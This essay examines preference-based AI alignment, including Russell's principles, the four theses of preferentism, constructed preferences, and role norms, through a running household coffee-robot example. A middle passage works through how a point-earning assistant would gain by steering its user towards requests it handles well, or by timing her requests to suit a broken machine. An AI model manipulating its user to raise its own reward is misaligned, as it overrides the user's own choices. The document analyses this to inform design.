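In his book, Russell uses "preference" for everything a person might care about, however far in the future. These principles would be easy to dismiss if the word meant only tastes, such as liking tea more than coffee. He asks readers to imagine watching two films, each showing in detail a life they might lead, and saying which they prefer. The answer could depend on whether a sister recovers from an illness, or on whether the life makes sense as a whole. The principles therefore allow for people who are unselfish or care about more than comfort. They also allow for people who choose badly, because they treat behaviour only as evidence of what a person prefers. Assistance games, which express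 the principles mathematically, have versions for people who reason imperfectly and for people who don't yet know what they want.

Russell also defends the view on moral grounds, holding that people are entitled to pursue their own objectives and machines are not. If a machine served something other than people's preferences, that objective would most likely come from its manufacturer. Russell also lists problems that the principles leave open, including the preferences of evil people, the wish to be better off than others, and preferences that change.

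### Four theses, and how common they are

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the broader outlook *preferentism* and divide it into four theses. A *utility function* here is a rule that gives each outcome a number. Unlike the usual reward function, it can score a whole history at once.

| Thesis | For the coffee robot | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People roughly maximise a utility function | Ana's choices reveal her weights, apart from random slips | Her departures aren't random, and her values may not fit on one scale |
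| Rational agents maximise expected utility | The robot should score every outcome and pursue the best average | A rational agent can leave some outcomes unranked |
| A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences | Do what Ana prefers | Her preferences change, conflict and may be unacceptable |
| A system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences | Combine everyone's weights | The total can hide injustice to a few |

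For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82%, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. 91% didn't specify which group of people's values they meant.

The figures for preferences and utility probably overstate how dominant these ideas are across the field. The reviewers drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known papers on learning from human feedback, including the 2017 backflip study. A method that fits a reward to comparisons uses preferences and maximises utility almost by definition. The 79% figure also depends on judgement. Pairs of readers agreed 75% of the time about whether a paper defined values, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.22 on a scale where 1 is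 perfect.

### Choices that no utility function explains

Suppose the robot asks Ana whether it may take route A. She agrees nine times out of ten when it tells her that the laptop stays dry on 99 trips in 100, but only one time in ten when it tells her that one trip in 100 ruins the laptop. The two descriptions are equivalent, so a utility function over outcomes gives them the same value, and noisily rational choice predicts that she will agree equally often in both cases. A robot that pooled her answers would see her agree half the time and conclude that she doesn't care which route it takes.

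Psychologists call this a framing effect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite it, along with people's aversion to losses and their poor sense of very high and low probabilities, as evidence that human errors are systematic. A defender of Russell can reply that the human model is at fault and that Ana still has a preference. The robot could learn how wording affects her, or show her both descriptions together and let her think. This is a good reply if she then settles on an answer. If she keeps wavering, the robot cannot know which description brought out her real preference, or whether she has one.

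The first thesis is also weak because, without limits on the utility function, no behaviour could count against it. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges maximises a function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other. A robot that never moves also maximises a function of this kind. A useful version of the thesis has to restrict the function, for example to a weighted sum of features, but people's behaviour often violates such restrictions.

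### Values without a common scale

Suppose Ana has bought a second robot to help her father, who is 84 and unsteady on his feet. He likes to carry his own tea upstairs, and the robot could carry it for him. If he makes the trip daily and has a 1 in 2,000 chance of falling each time, his chance of falling within a year is about 17%. A weighted sum requires a figure for how much independence is worth that risk. He may not have one, in which case the two options are unranked, as routes B and D were for Ana.

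A person's choice establishes only what they do on that occasion, though an economist might say it also reveals the rate at which they trade risk against other things they want. If someone carries tea at a yearly risk of 17% but would stop at 50%, that rate would lie between the two. On another day, though, the same person might have stopped at 30%. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two decision experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference don't allow.

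How much this matters depends on the task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people readily trade off their values when they buy groceries or plan a journey, and that a single reward number is adequate for such tasks. McCay argues in a 2025 article that conflicts between values such as justice and efficiency could slow the automation of legal work, though not stop it. In any case, a ranking with gaps is still a ranking of preferences, and conditional preference networks can store one, so the objection defeats the single number but not Russell's first principle.

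Defenders of the second thesis argue that gaps leave an agent open to exploitation, like the robot that swapped route D for B and then B for a longer version of D. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in 2023 that an agent can prevent this with a simple rule of never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up D, the robot would refuse the longer D.

Gaps in a preference ranking might make a system safer. Suppose an assistant earns a point for each request it carries out, and succeeds with 95% of requests for coffee but only 40% of requests to clean the oven. If it ranks weeks by their total points, it gains 0.55 points on average each time it persuades its user to ask for coffee instead of oven cleaning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that such a system should compare outcomes only when they contain the same sequence of requests. It would then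 not rank a week of coffee requests against a week of oven-cleaning requests, so it would have no reason to steer the user towards either.

The assistant might still have a reason to influence the timing of Ana's requests. Suppose half of her requests are for coffee, and the coffee machine is broken one day in ten. If the assistant leaves her alone, 45% of her requests are for coffee when the machine works, 5% are for coffee when it is broken, and 50% are for the oven. If it steers her towards the oven when the machine is broken and towards coffee when it works, it can change this to 50% coffee with a working machine and 50% oven. The oven share is unchanged and the coffee requests go better, so an assistant that plans over probabilities would prefer to manipulate her. The researchers say it is unclear how to engineer such gaps at scale.

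### Preferences that people construct

The deepest objection is that a person's motivation starts with values and reasons, from which they work out what they prefer, often at the moment of choosing. Experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in the early 1970s support this view. Participants considered pairs of bets, such as a near-certain chance of $4 and a one-in-three chance of $16. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If both answers had come from one stored preference, they would have matched. A robot that asked Ana to compare two trips on Monday and to rate them on Tuesday could get similarly inconsistent answers.

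Constructed preferences needn't be arbitrary. Ana would probably object to a soaked laptop however anyone asked her. But a preference without its reason is a poor guide to new situations. Suppose she has always chosen route B over route A, either because a spill could destroy unsaved work or because repairs are expensive. A weight on laptops fits her choices equally well in both cases, but it leads to different behaviour from either reason:

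| Object in the way | Weight on laptops | Reason: work could be lost | Reason: repairs are expensive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten notes | Go over | Go around | Go over |
| New phone, fully backed up | Go over | Go over | Go around |
| Empty laptop, waiting for recycling | Go around | Go over | Go over |

Choosing better features answers much of the objection, at least for coffee. A robot that scores lost work and repair bills instead of laptops will get every row right, given the correct weights. Better features help less with a quality such as helpfulness, because judging whether an action helped someone means estimating that person's goal and then working out whether the action brought it closer. A feature can be a program that does this, but then the robot is storing a way of evaluating actions as well as a weight for the result.

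Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that someone who puts career before relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and the ranking is the same either way. They also argue that nobody can elicit preferences without some theory of what people value, because there are infinitely many possible comparisons. For instance, to find out whether a person has integrity, one has to know to ask about a choice between telling the truth and being kind.

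### A robot that stores reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe human decisions in three stages, which they call *evaluate, commensurate, decide*. People first judge the options by several separate standards. Then they weigh the standards against each other as far as they can in that context, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, they choose an action that fits the resulting order. This is a model of people and not a design for robots, but it suggests what the coffee robot could store:

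- **Evaluate:** ways of estimating how much work a spill could destroy, how long Ana will wait, and whether a trip will wake the cat
- **Commensurate:** Ana's trade-offs and where they apply, such as "in the office, a minute's delay is worth it to protect unsaved work", plus a note that she has never weighed hot coffee against the cat's sleep
- **Decide:** a rule for gaps, such as asking Ana if she is free and otherwise leaving the cat alone

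When the laptop has unsaved work on it, the robot rejects route A. It can't rank B against D because of the cat, so it asks for guidance. If Ana saves her work to a server, the robot's estimate of the possible loss falls to almost nothing. Route A is then the best option because it is quick and doesn't pass the cat, and Ana hasn't had to give any new feedback.

Ordinary comparisons don't record people's reasons. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes adding labels that do so when training language models, much as Hwang and colleagues did for a simulated robot arm. The labels help only if people know their reasons, and often they don't. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. A robot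 should therefore test a stated reason before relying on it. If Ana says she is worried about losing work, the robot can ask whether she would mind it passing over the laptop that has no work on it.

A preferentist could accept all of this as a better way to predict preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues come close to agreeing, since they regard preferences as useful evidence of a person's values, but they object to making preferences the target.

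### What people choose, say, would want and benefit from

Much of this debate draws on a 2020 paper in which the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things an AI system could follow, including a person's instructions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were informed and rational, their interests, and moral values. Several of these differ for Ana at five o'clock. She said in the morning that she wanted tea, but now she reaches for coffee. If she knew that the tea in the cupboard has nearly as much caffeine, she would want hot milk. Going home to rest might do her the most good.

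A person's choices carry moral weight because it is her life, but they aren't always better or worse evidence than her words. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of about 250 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to the same places, over 90% of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. In that case people's actions were better than their words, but with an addiction the words are usually better.

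Preferences can also reflect a lack of options. Li cites Amartya Sen's point that people adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances. A care-home resident may never ask to go outside because for years nobody had time to take her, so a robot that learned only from her requests would never offer to take her out.

Informed preferences are meant to correct such distortions, but somebody has to decide what counts as informed and which circumstances distort a choice. Edelman and colleagues argue that we can't answer these questions from the idea of a preference alone, so each correction relies on an outside judgement. They are right, but a robot rarely needs a complete theory. When Ana lacks a fact about caffeine that would change her mind, the robot can tell her and let her choose, which is better than silently serving the hot milk she would want if she knew more.

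Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the person living it. Some say pleasure, others the satisfaction of desires, and others a list of goods such as health, friendship and knowledge. Derek Parfit raised a problem for the desire theory in 1984. In his example, you meet a stranger with a serious illness and strongly want them to recover. Years later, after you have forgotten the meeting, they do. Your desire has been satisfied, but your life hasn't gone any better. Russell's wide sense of "preference" includes desires like this one, so satisfying someone's preferences and benefiting them are different aims. The list theory has a difficulty too, which John Rawls illustrated in 1971 with a talented man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. A robot that followed the list would keep trying to find him friends, even though he would get no pleasure from them.

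A household robot should probably treat a person's well-being as a reason to inform, warn or offer, and leave the decision to them. *Position* (2026) argues for less deference to preferences, at least in aggregate, because even coherent and legitimate ones can drive a society towards dysfunction. It recommends aligning AI with people's aspirations, such as wanting accurate answers instead of flattering ones. But aspirations are what people would want on reflection, so they are a kind of informed preference.

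No common form of feedback measures informed preferences or well-being directly:

| Feedback | What it measures | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations, pushes and takeovers | What a person chooses | Options they couldn't carry out or didn't think of |
| Instructions and typed corrections | What a person says they want | Anything they didn't think to mention |
| Comparisons and ratings by the user | Which behaviour looks better to the user at that moment | Later or hidden effects |
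| Comparisons by a paid judge | Whether behaviour meets the standard in the judge's instructions | What this particular user wants |
| Answers after the user has seen the consequences | Roughly what an informed user would want | Effects that take years to appear |
| Records of sleep, health or falls | Part of what is good for a person | Whether the person cares about it |

The paid judge's role is especially unclear. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a judge may stand in for the designers, provide independent evidence, or have the authority to decide on the public's behalf. If a judge who prefers route B is standing in for the designers, the designers can overrule that choice whenever they disagree. If the judge has authority, the designers can't overrule it, but they need a representative group of judges and should expect them to differ. Coyne recommends choosing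 the judge's role separately for each aspect of the behaviour. For the coffee robot, experts could estimate the risk to laptops while a cross-section of office workers decided how much risk is acceptable.

### The norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow the standards of its social role instead of preferences, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should be a good assistant, which means not assuming it knows what someone wants, helping with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, giving people's values priority over passing requests when the two conflict, and respecting everyone else.

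They argue that RLHF already works partly like this. Developers usually ask judges whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it, so the judges are applying a standard. Defining standards by role can also preserve differences that averaging would hide. In Li's example of a hospital, nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, and physicians on accurate diagnosis and treatment.

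An assistant with a role still needs to know people's preferences. A good waiter has to bring what the customer ordered, and the researchers say that assistants would have to learn what each user prefers. The role's norms govern how an assistant uses that knowledge.

They can also change the result when people disagree. Suppose that in the office where some people gain 1 point from route A and others lose 10, only 1% of the staff lose. The average effect of route A is then 0.99 − 0.10 = +0.89 points, so a robot that maximizes the average carries the coffee over their laptops. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a rule. The owner of a soaked laptop has a far stronger complaint than anyone who waits a few more seconds, however many people wait, so the robot should go around. But comparing the complaints still requires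 knowing how much each person minds.

Somebody also has to set the norms. Where the people affected haven't reached an agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use the one those people would hypothetically reach. For a household robot, the manufacturer would probably decide what that agreement is, which brings back the worry about manufacturers that made preferences attractive. It is better for the people affected to actually participate, but Li warns that the quality of participation depends on whether a community has the institutions to support it, so it could deepen existing inequalities.

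People may not need to agree on standards first. In *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, Pattison (2025) defends preference-based methods, arguing that people can improve a system one comparison at a time without an account of perfect justice. Pattison draws on political philosophers such as Sen, who observed that someone who prefers red wine to white may still prefer either to a mixture, even though the mixture is closer to red than white is. Knowing the ideal therefore doesn't tell you which of two imperfect options is better. In the version published in 2026, Pattison concludes that preference-based alignment has a robust moral foundation.

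This is a strong reply to anyone who wants a complete theory of value before building a robot, but a weaker one to the complaint that comparisons leave out reasons, which a robot needs when it meets something new. It also assumes that judges can see the harm they are trying to reduce. Pattison allows that ideals may matter more for long-term planning, positive duties and work across cultures. Edelman and colleagues, who want richer models of value, concede that their alternative is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

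### When the role and the owner conflict

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant might try to dissuade someone who wishes harm out of anger, and might refuse to harm others directly. Conflicts in a home are usually less serious, and one workable approach is to let only the person a norm protects waive it. If Ana is in a hurry and tells the coffee robot to go over her own laptop, it should warn her once and then do it, but it should go around if the laptop is Ben's.

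The case of Ana's father is harder because the owner and the user are different people. Ana paid for the robot, and she tells it to stop him carrying his tea upstairs and to report how much whisky he drinks. A human carer would normally let a competent adult take his own risks, and would keep his private matters confidential. Those norms protect him, so Ana can't waive them just because she owns the robot. The robot can offer to carry the cup, follow him up the stairs and call for help if he falls. It should also tell Ana which of her instructions it won't follow, preferably before she buys it.

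If he no longer understands the danger of the stairs, the norm changes, and a robot is poorly equipped to judge when that has happened. His family and doctor should make that decision with him while he still can, and write it down where the robot can read it.
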